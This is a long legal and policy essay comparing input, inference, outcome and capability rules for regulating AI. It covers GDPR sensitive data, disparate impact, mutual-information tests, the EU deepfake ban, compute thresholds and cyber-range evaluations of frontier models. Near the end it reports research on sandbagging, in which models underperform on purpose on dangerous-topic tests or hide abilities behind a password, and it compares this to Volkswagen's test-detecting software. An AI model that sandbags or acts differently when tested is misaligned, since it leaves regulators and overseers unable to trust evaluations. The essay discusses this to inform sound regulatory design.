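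In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court applied the same reasoning to visits to websites and apps. A firm that records visits to health or religious sites may be processing sensitive data even if it is not trying to learn anything sensitive and even if any inference about the visitor would be wrong. If the firm collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9 covers the whole dataset.

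The next case, *Lindenapotheke* (2024), concerned a German pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that each order contained health data and that the pharmacy had not obtained explicit consent. The Court held that the orders were health data, even though customers often buy such medicines for other people and an order is therefore weak evidence about the buyer's own health. It was enough that there was "a certain degree of probability" that the medicines were for the customer.

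Lawyers disagree about what that phrase means. Fiorentini (2024), in *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, reads it as a new probability test, added to the earlier test of whether data can reveal a sensitive fact. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* concludes that the probability of a deduction is irrelevant. The Court gave no figure and used the phrase to answer the point about buying for others, so it was probably explaining why it did not require certainty rather than setting a threshold for firms to calculate. It is therefore unclear whether weak cues are covered. A model that looks for a rare trait may be wrong about nearly four in five of the people it flags, as in the earlier example, but after the *Meta* ruling a firm cannot defend itself by showing that a conclusion was wrong.

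Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court in *Lindenapotheke*, had proposed a narrower test based on how certain the conclusion is, given the data, the context and who holds the data. Under that test, the pharmacy's orders would have fallen outside Article 9 because they allow only hypothetical conclusions. Szpunar also pointed out that asking for consent might lead a buyer to say who the medicine was for, which would reveal more than the order did. Fiorentini finds the test persuasive, and it would be easier for shopkeepers to follow. But it gives weight to whether the holder has the expertise to interpret the data, and that factor is less useful now that a language model supplies much of that expertise cheaply.

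Two other rulings have kept the protection broad. *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta* explains that the Court gave a narrow reading to the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The privacy activist Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, but that did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising. In a later case about a false and harmful advertisement, the Court held that an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them, according to the legal news site Mondaq. A large marketplace can hardly do that without software that checks every advertisement for sensitive facts, so a rule meant to limit inferences about such facts also requires the marketplace to make some.

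### The attempt to narrow Article 9

The European Commission considered reversing this line of cases in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law that is separate from the AI Act amendments already in force. A draft leaked in November 2025, and the privacy organisation noyb published its wording in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025). The draft would have limited most special categories to data that "directly reveals" the sensitive fact. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a statement like "I am Muslim" would have kept its protection, while a record of visits to a health clinic would have lost it.

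Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* notes that the Commission dropped the change to the scope of sensitive data before publishing the official proposal. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved".

ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a proposed exception, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. In February 2026 the data protection authorities asked for a clearer limit on it, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They understood it to cover "incidental or residual" processing. On that reading, it would be little help to a firm that deliberately uses a model to guess its customers' religion.

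The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data but accepted the use of sensitive data in AI training, with added safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticised the result as more AI training and less data protection. The European Parliament has no position yet, so the Court's broad reading of Article 9 stands. Parliament's camps were far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026), and its talks have since paused because of divisions within the largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

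### If almost everything is sensitive

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove objects to treating sensitive data as a separate legal category. If the law counts data as sensitive whenever they allow sensitive inferences, he argues, nearly all personal data qualify, because algorithms can infer health, religion or politics from almost anything. If the law excludes inferences, the protection is easy to avoid. Solove would replace the categories with rules based on how data are used and the harm or risk that results.

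European practice partly supports his objection. Baker McKenzie advises online shops to check whether selling halal or kosher food, or political merchandise, means they process sensitive data. Fiorentini suggests that the purchase of a book about a politician could count as sensitive data, even if the book is a present, and warns of "data protection terrorism", in which even careful firms can never be sure they comply.

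The Court answers that the rule is meant to be broad, which is coherent but doesn't tell a grocer what to do. A more practical reply is that some data reveal more than others. One website visit may provide a few hundredths of a bit of information about someone's sex, while a spouse's name may be enough to establish their sexual orientation. A legislator could exempt the weakest evidence, as Szpunar's test would in effect have done. But weak evidence adds up, so a grocery order that is harmless alone may not be harmless when combined with the 49 before it in a customer's account.

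Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023), in force for most companies since March 2024, applies to information that a company uses to link a consumer with a health condition. The Act expressly covers health information that algorithms or machine learning derive from non-health data. The state's attorney general gives the example of a retailer that assigns shoppers a pregnancy score based on what they buy. The score is protected health data, but the purchase data is not if the retailer never uses it to identify anyone's condition.

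Washington's rule is inference-based in the strict sense because it applies when a company draws the conclusion or sets out to, whereas Article 9 can apply as soon as the conclusion is possible. Solove's objection therefore has much less force against Washington's rule. The rule also places less of a burden on a pharmacy that merely posts a parcel of cough syrup, at least for the inference. A company that does draw the conclusion, or sets out to, must obtain consent for uses beyond what the customer asked for, and consumers can sue if it does not.

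The drawback of targeting inferences is that outsiders rarely see a company make one. Washington's law also excludes people acting as employees, so it doesn't protect staff whose employer scores their emails for anger. Solove's alternative would cover that employer if the monitoring caused enough harm, but the employer would find it harder to know in advance what was allowed.

### Emotions in recorded calls

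Article 9 would not cover most of those anger scores either. Its list includes health, so it would probably cover a score for depression, but anger is neither an illness nor a belief. The Hungarian authority's decision against Budapest Bank shows how data protection law can still deal with such an inference.

The bank's software picked out keywords in customer service calls and rated the callers' emotional state. Staff used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and fined it 250 million forints. It relied on the GDPR's general duties, which apply to all personal data, rather than on Article 9. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority also cited an earlier opinion in which EU data protection bodies had warned of the high risk of AI that detects emotions.

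Those duties would also cover transcripts and emails, but a regulator must weigh each case, usually after a firm has used the system. A firm with a better reason or better safeguards than the bank had might win its case.

Inference rules have a weakness that better drafting will not easily fix. They apply when someone derives a named fact, but a model can reproduce the effect of that fact without deriving it. The car insurer's model did this, and the result was visible only in the prices.

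### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law began to regulate results of this kind with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had not been shown to relate to job performance. The Supreme Court held that they were unlawful regardless of the company's intent. Congress later wrote this doctrine, called disparate impact, into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on employment discrimination.

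A worker bringing a claim must first show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can then defend it as job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

The best-known benchmark for the first step is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, that counts as evidence of disparate impact. This is only a rule of thumb, and it can miss large differences in rejection rates. If an employer accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold, but it rejects the second group five times as often.

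EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, which covers a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* (Langenbucher, 2022) explains how both systems treat proxies in lending. A lender that openly uses sex to predict default cannot justify this by showing that the prediction is accurate. If it uses a factor that correlates with sex, such as part-time work, the correlation alone does not make this direct discrimination, and the case depends on the practice's effect.

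Unlike rules on inputs and inferences, an outcome rule works without anyone knowing what the proxy is. It would apply to hospital software that relied on race detected from X-rays, even if no radiologist could explain how the software detected it. But it can miss deliberate discrimination that leaves the totals equal, such as when a bank offers loans to Black applicants who are reluctant to borrow and white applicants who are keen to.

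Swisher argues in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026) that algorithms also complicate the first step. A worker normally has to identify the practice that caused the disparity, but when a model has a hundred inputs, there may be no single one responsible. This is a smaller obstacle in employment than Swisher suggests, because Title VII lets a court treat a decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated. Getting the evidence may be harder. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue. In May 2026 it refused to give him Workday's bias-testing data, accepting that the company's lawyers had selected the data to give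 legal advice. Law firms now advise employers to run bias tests through their lawyers for this reason.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever possible and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The order's effect in each field depends on the doctrine's legal source, since a president can change how agencies behave but cannot repeal a statute.

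In employment, the doctrine is part of Title VII itself, so workers such as Mobley can still sue. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, no longer helps them. It told its staff to close investigations that rested only on disparate impact.

In housing, the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), and that ruling still binds lower courts. In January 2026, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed eliminating its disparate impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts, as Swisher notes. This would not end such claims, but it would remove HUD's detailed guidance on how to prove them and defend against them. HUD's 2019 attempt to define a close proxy at least gave lenders a test they could dispute.

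Rules that target outcomes are most vulnerable in credit. The text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention effects, and Langenbucher noted in 2022 that the Supreme Court had never decided whether disparate impact applies to consumer credit. Lenders and regulators had relied on Regulation B and its official commentary, which recognised an "effects test". In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, moved to delete the test and to state that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The change would keep the rule against considering race as an input and the ban on intentional use of proxies, but it would remove the test that could apply to a model like the random forest in the mortgage study, which widened the gap in interest rates without using race.

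### State rules on proxies

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and from using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". It also requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions.

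The first of Illinois's two bans targets outcomes and applies whatever data the employer used. The second covers only zip codes used as a proxy, so an employer who uses them to estimate commuting times can argue that it does not apply. It also leaves out other possible proxies, such as first names, colleges and dialect. The ban on zip codes is easier to understand and check, but the ban on outcomes covers more cases.

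California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one, instead of listing inputs. This definition covers proxies that nobody has thought of yet, but the regulations do not say how strong the correlation must be. As Gillis found with mortgage data, most useful inputs carry some information about protected attributes.

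Colorado's most developed rule is a 2021 insurance statute that covers insurers' use of outside consumer data and of algorithms that rely on it. The statute treats that use as unfair discrimination if the data or model correlates with a protected attribute, the result is disproportionately negative for the group, and that result exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with the insurer's actual losses and costs. The third condition lets insurers price real risk. It may be too permissive, because a factor that predicts claims only by tracking a protected attribute still predicts claims. On that reading, both car insurers in the earlier example could defend their prices, although only one was discriminating by proxy. The Colorado regulator's 2023 draft test, which adds the protected attribute back to the model and measures changes in the other coefficients, was better designed to distinguish them.

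Colorado also passed a general law on high-risk AI decisions in 2024, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. In a December 2025 order, the president singled out that law for criticism and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. As with the federal statutes, the order itself does not repeal any law.

### A ceiling on mutual information

Swisher proposes a more exact test. The law would presume proxy discrimination if the mutual information between a system's output and a protected attribute exceeded a fixed ceiling, for example 0.1 bits or 10% of the attribute's entropy.

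In his example, a hiring tool considers 500 white and 500 Black applicants and recommends 80% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black ones. Anyone who sees whether an applicant was recommended can guess the applicant's race correctly four times out of five. The mutual information between race and recommendation is 0.278 bits, well over the ceiling. Because the test uses only the output, applicants would not have to work out which input caused the disparity.

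Swisher compares the ceiling with the four-fifths rule, but the two can give very different answers. For two groups of equal size with selection rates *a* and *b*, the mutual information is

$$I=H\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)-\frac{H(a)+H(b)}{2}$$

where *H* is the entropy of a yes-or-no decision with that rate.

| Selection rates | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Four-fifths rule | Mutual information (bits) | Ceiling of 0.1 |
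|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.25 | Fails | 0.278 | Over |
| 65% and 35% | 0.54 | Fails | 0.066 | Under |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | Passes, exactly at the line | 0.007 | Under |
| 10% and 0% | 0 | Fails | 0.052 | Under |
| 100% and 80% | 0.80 | Passes, exactly at the line | 0.108 | Over |

Rates of 50% and 40% exactly meet the four-fifths line but reach only 7% of Swisher's ceiling. A tool with rates of 65% and 35% clearly fails the four-fifths rule but would face no presumption under Swisher's. For rates equally far above and below 50%, the presumption begins only at about 68% and 32%, where one group's rate is less than half the other's.

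The fourth row is the most troubling because an employer could recommend one white applicant in ten and no Black applicants and still stay under the ceiling. The employer rejects 95% of all applicants, so a rejection reveals little about an applicant's race. The test is therefore weakest when employers accept only a small share of applicants, as many do.

Lowering the ceiling would not fix this. A ceiling of 0.007 bits would flag selection rates of 80% and 70% (0.010 bits), which pass the four-fifths rule, but not rates of 10% and 5% (just under 0.007 bits), which fail it badly. No single ceiling can reproduce the four-fifths rule, because mutual information treats selections and rejections alike, while the four-fifths rule compares only selections.

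Swisher's percentage version does help when one group is small, because a limit in bits can then miss a disparity. If Black applicants made up only 5% of the pool, the rates in his example would give 0.056 bits and pass. Dividing by the entropy of race in that pool gives about 20%, twice the suggested limit. With equal groups, that entropy is 1 bit, so dividing by it doesn't change the table's figures.

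Even a perfectly impartial tool would show about 0.007 bits on average by chance among 100 applicants. If the tool gave scores from 1 to 100 instead of a yes or no, chance would produce roughly 0.07 bits even with 1,000 applicants. A workable law would need to correct for sample size and specify which output to measure. Swisher adds that firms can usually run the test on data they already have, but this is doubtful for lenders and insurers, who often don't know their customers' race.

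Swisher combines the ceiling with an assessment before a firm uses a system. The firm would disclose its data and design, an agency or independent auditor would analyse them, and the public could comment. A firm that exceeded the ceiling would have to show that it had a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design existed. For jobs and housing, he would assign the analysis to the two federal agencies that are now withdrawing from disparate impact, although he suggests private audits as a fallback. The assessment may well be the more useful half of the proposal, because it would produce the evidence that Mobley could not get.

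### Legitimate differences between groups

The ceiling applies to how closely decisions follow race or sex, whatever the reason. Suppose a job requires a licence that 80% of one group and 20% of another hold, and a tool recommends exactly the people who have it. The mutual information is again 0.278 bits. Among people with the same licence status, the recommendation reveals nothing more about their group, so an auditor could report zero by measuring only the information that remains once the licence is known. Someone would still have to decide whether the job really needs the licence, which is the old question of business necessity.

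The same problem arises with the car insurers. Place reveals 0.278 bits about a driver's sex in both countries, because each also has an 80–20 split, and each insurer's price reveals the place. Both insurers would exceed the ceiling by the same amount, though one is pricing sex and the other dangerous roads. Swisher presents the test as a way to tell whether a neutral classification is standing in for a protected group. The test can show that the classification could serve as a substitute, but not whether the firm finds it useful for that reason.

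His generous ceiling can be an advantage when the differences between groups are smaller. In the earlier example of a lender, 80% of one group and 60% of the other would repay. A lender that approved exactly those people would fail the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75. If the groups were equal in size, it would stay under his ceiling, at only 0.035 bits, and avoid the presumption. Whether it should avoid the presumption depends on why the repayment rates differ. If past discrimination left one group with less savings, an accurate lender passes that disadvantage on, and a court cannot determine from either number whether the lender should do so.

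### The constitutional objection

Critics of disparate impact argue that it pushes firms to consider race to avoid liability, which may conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The objection gained strength in 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions*. Swisher answers that a ceiling on mutual information constrains a system's design and doesn't benefit or burden any individual because of race. He accepts that a hostile court might disagree.

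Such a court might start from two earlier cases. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court upheld disparate impact in housing but warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. Swisher's presumption would rest on a single statistic. A firm could rebut it only by showing a compelling interest, which is much harder than showing business necessity.

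How a developer gets under the ceiling may therefore matter as much as the ceiling itself. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race, such as a lower pass mark for Black applicants. Dropping an input for everyone, or editing everyone's data with one formula, as LEACE does, is easier to defend because the system never uses an applicant's race. But the developer has to consider race when choosing the formula, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether that alone is a racial classification.

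## Rules that target capabilities, and the case for input rules

Outcome rules face a constitutional objection because they compare groups of people. A capability-based rule avoids that objection because it depends on what a system can do or produce. The EU's newest AI ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, comes close to such a rule. It covers systems that generate realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

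### Banning an output

The ban applies whatever the input data. It covers an app that undresses someone in an uploaded holiday photo and one that makes the same picture from a written description. A developer cannot avoid it by switching to another kind of data, as the seller of an emotion recognition system can.

*EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, earlier in 2026. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decisions, supported a ban because existing law mainly addressed how such images spread on platforms rather than how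 people make them.

Grok is a general chatbot, and almost any good image generator could produce the same pictures, so a ban on the capability alone would remove most image generators from the market. In comments to the Council of the EU, Ireland supported banning systems that "enable" such content, which could have had roughly that effect. Finland did not want new prohibitions that might delay the rest of the amendments.

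The European Union settled on a narrower rule with separate tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks it by selling a system that is intended to make the banned material, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and whose design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Someone who uses an unsafe image generator to draw landscapes doesn't break the rule, and neither does someone who gets a banned image by accident.

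Recital 12 of the amending regulation states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. Its examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, so the standard will rise as safeguards improve. A filter that satisfies a regulator in 2026 might not in 2028. Developers of open-source models cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, and their duty to correct misuse takes into account how the model was released.

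The resulting rule covers the capability that remains after safeguards, but what counts as "significant" modification is open to argument. A model that produces the images after a rephrased prompt clearly needs no modification, while hours of retraining would probably count as significant.

Enforcement may be the weaker part. According to The Brussels Times, 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Jarovsky (2026) also points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is smaller for small firms, at €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower. A small company with annual turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000.

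The digital rights network EDRi accepts that the ban addresses real harms, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibitions. It also objects that European companies may still export systems that are illegal in the EU. The Act does apply to foreign providers that sell into the EU (consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

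### "Capable of inferring emotions"

The ban on inferring emotions at work raises the same problem for general-purpose tools. A company that sells emotion recognition software does not infer anyone's emotions itself, because its customers do that later. The European Commission addresses this in footnote 152 of its 2025 Guidelines. When a company places a system on the market, it is enough that the technology is "capable of inferring emotions".

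Under the Commission's limit to biometric data, the footnote covers software that can read emotions from faces, voices or similar signals. The Act's wording does not require that limit. Without it, the footnote would cover any model that can distinguish an angry message from a cheerful one, which includes every capable language model. The workplace condition would then be the only limit, and developers routinely sell general models to workplaces.

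Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the Commission is more lenient toward general-purpose systems. It accepts that a provider may not know where its customers will use an emotion recognition feature. The provider may exclude the banned use in its terms, explain the exclusion in its instructions, and act against misuse it learns about. It should not monitor everything its customers do. Under this approach, the capability alone does not make a general system illegal, so footnote 152 makes most sense for products aimed at employers or schools.

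A legislator who dropped the biometric limit would have to decide which fact triggers the ban. The choice matters most for general tools.

| The ban applies because of | General chatbot sold to offices | Staff-monitoring product with a mood dashboard | Employer who has the chatbot score staff emails for anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Seller breaks the ban | Seller breaks the ban | Seller had already broken it |
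| Intended purpose | Lawful to sell | Seller breaks the ban | No breach, if the seller intended other uses |
| Actual use | Lawful to sell | Lawful to sell, unlawful to switch on | Employer breaks the ban |

A capability test is the hardest to evade, but it would prohibit the sale of a tool that most offices use for other things. A test of intended purpose is less restrictive, but the Act defines that purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so a careful vendor can describe a mood dashboard as something else. A rule on actual use applies to the conduct that the legislator objects to, but regulators have to find that conduct company by company.

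The deepfake ban combines these tests, and a legislator could copy it for emotion inference. Its safeguard requirement would work less well there. A filter can recognise a nude body in an image, but the sentence "She sounds angry" is lawful when it helps an agent answer a customer and unlawful when it goes into an employee's file. A filter checking that sentence may have no information about where it will end up. In the earlier test, GPT-4o answered more than half the time despite an instruction to refuse, which also suggests that refusal training is unreliable here. Legislators could reasonably expect providers to block obvious cases, such as a request to rank 200 named employees by mood. For other cases, a rule based on purpose and use fits emotion inference better.

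### Computing power as a presumption

The most advanced models may not yet have caused the harm that worries legislators, so there may be no harmful use for a rule to target. The European Parliament's research service describes the AI Act as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

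The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

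Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, using a common rule of thumb:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it needs about 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over. Nobody has to run the model to find this out, and an inspector can compare the answer with the developer's records of chips and electricity. Unlike the lower threshold for biological models in the revoked US order, this one ignores the type of data, so mixing in other text makes no difference.

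The threshold is a rough guide to what a model can do. It counts the computing power used to train a model but not the computing power used to answer questions, and models often solve harder problems when they can reason for longer. A small model can also gain abilities with little computing power by training on a larger model's answers. The threshold will also match the definition less well over time, because the most advanced models keep improving while 10²⁵ stays the same until the Commission changes it. Outside estimates already put GPT-4, released in 2023, above the threshold. A regulator can therefore use the presumption to identify which developers to question, but can learn little from it about how those developers' current models differ.

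### Testing the capability directly

Some AI companies have their own rules that depend on a specific capability. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system, given only a broad goal.

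The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the closest public test of this in December 2026. Its paper, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, describes a cyber range, or simulated company network, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. A model had to break in without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
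|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). All three models almost certainly used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, so the EU's presumption would apply equally to all of them, even though one failed every attempt at the test and the other two succeeded every time.

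Anyone testing a capability directly also has to decide whether the model includes its safeguards. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results show what someone could do with a stolen or altered copy. Under the EU's deepfake ban, by contrast, a system is assessed with its safeguards in place. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. But one undefended simulation falls short of "many" real systems, and the result is stronger evidence of rapid progress than of what would happen at a company with an alert security team.

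Other tests show less dramatic results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the levels evidently do not match how difficult the challenges are for the model. Legislators would need to know the reason for this mismatch before setting a legal threshold at "hard".

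### What a test can miss

A model's success on a test proves that it has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring the capability out. They may have used poor instructions, given the model too few tools or stopped too early. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and testers can never be sure it is complete.

Testers can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model breaks into a given network in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who makes 10 attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who makes 50 has a 92% chance of at least one. At $168 per attempt, the criminal would spend about $8,400. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed an earlier and easier range in 2 of 10 attempts in spring 2026. Even a model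 with a true success rate of 20% would fail every attempt in about one of every nine 10-attempt tests.

One answer is to change the burden of proof. A rule could apply whenever a developer cannot rule out the Critical level, as OpenAI initially announced it could not for the forthcoming Astra model. This would catch more of the dangerous models that tests underestimate, but it would also restrict some harmless ones.

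The tests take little effort to run but a lot to build. Constantin reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from a security company, and that its chief executive had expected the range to remain a useful test for much longer. Once every new model passes a test, it can no longer be used to rank them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described the same problem in July, and quoted the co-founder of a security company who thought existing tests were very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. A law that named a particular test would need frequent amendment, while one that let a regulator choose the test would give developers less warning.

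A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 could follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping up their scores elsewhere. They also trained models to hide an ability until a user supplied a password. The experiments do not show that models fail selectively unprompted, but a developer with money at stake could arrange for a model to do so.

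Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software in its diesel cars that used signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure to detect an official emissions test. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions in normal driving reached up to 40 times the legal limit. The fraud began to emerge after university researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road.

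*The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) describes a precedent for the scandal. In the 1990s, makers of truck engines also designed engines that passed the American test but polluted more on the motorway. Coglianese and Nash argue that any rule that relies on a test encourages firms to focus on passing the test, which doesn't always produce the result the regulator wanted.

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) compares rules that set a result and let firms choose how to reach it with rules that prescribe the method. Rules that set a result let firms find cheaper or better methods, but they depend on the regulator's ability to specify, measure and monitor performance. That advantage may disappear where information about performance is unreliable or too costly to obtain. Outcome-based and capability-based rules for AI need the same kind of information.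 An input-based prohibition resembles a rule that prescribes the method, since it tells a firm how to build or run its system, and it remains usable when nobody can measure the result.

### The case for input rules

Before buying a system, an employer can find out whether it uses a camera, but not whether a court will find a safeguard "adequate" or a correlation "close". The employer may not learn its approval rates by race until it has made several hundred decisions. Input rules also suit small firms, which rarely employ a statistician.

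Input rules are also relatively easy to enforce. An inspector needs a list of the data that enters the system, and can check it against the equipment and the software's connections. The inspector doesn't need to know any employee's race, prove what a model inferred or spend five months building a test. The check is most convincing when the input is physically absent. An office computer without a camera cannot record faces after the inspector leaves, whereas software that ignores its camera could comply only during the inspection, as Volkswagen's did.

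An even better argument for input rules is that they prevent collection. Under a rule that bans only the inference, an employer may keep the webcams running for some other reason and store the footage. That footage may leak, and later software may extract facts from it that nobody can extract today. Radiologists did not know that their X-rays revealed patients' race until a model detected it. If the employer never records employees' faces, no later model can recover facts that only the footage would have revealed. Not recording them protects employees even if the employer can still work out their mood from emails, because being filmed all day is intrusive in itself. Employees can also choose what they write far more easily than they can control their faces for eight hours.

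The last argument is that the permitted substitutes may be worse evidence. Some of the employees who look angry at their screens write polite emails, and an employer limited to emails will miss them. If the remaining scores are poor enough, the employer may stop buying them. But this depends on the employer noticing that the scores are poor. When employers in New Jersey and New York could no longer ask about criminal records, many apparently relied on race instead, a much cruder guide. A worse substitute can therefore lead employers to make more mistakes without making fewer decisions. The substitute can also be more intrusive, since some employees would rather have a machine watch their face in meetings than read all their messages.

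These arguments for an input rule are strongest when collecting the data does much of the harm, as with webcams, brain recordings and heart monitors. They are weaker for a fact such as an applicant's sex, which an employer usually knows anyway. In that case, the harm comes from the decision, and withholding the fact from the model may not change it much.

### Combining two rules in a call centre

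Suppose a call centre uses AI to rate how well its employees handle calls, and pays bonuses to those rated highest. An input rule bars the system from using the sound of employees' voices, their faces, or the timing of their typing, so it receives only transcripts. This removes the effect of accent and pitch on the rating model, and an inspector can confirm it by checking what that model receives. However, dialect survives in a transcript and may lower some employees' ratings.

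An outcome-based rule can deal with what remains. The call centre would compare bonus rates between ethnic groups and have to justify or correct a large gap. Suppose 60 of 200 employees from the majority group receive a bonus (30%) and 9 of 50 from a minority group do (18%), so the second rate is 60% of the first. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time, so the comparison is a reason to investigate rather than proof. With four times as many employees and the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

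This comparison is possible only if the input rule keeps ethnic origin out of the rating system without banning a separate file for testing. The EU's 2026 amendments allow something close to this. Under the new Article 4a of the AI Act, employers that use high-risk systems, as well as the companies that develop them, may exceptionally process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must secure the data, record why they need it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

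Article 4a permits such data only if other data would not be enough, so the call centre would probably have to start with a test that needs no record of ethnicity, such as rewriting the same transcripts in standard English and rating them again. If the ratings rise, dialect is part of the problem. That test finds only proxies someone has thought of, so the call centre would still need the comparison between groups.

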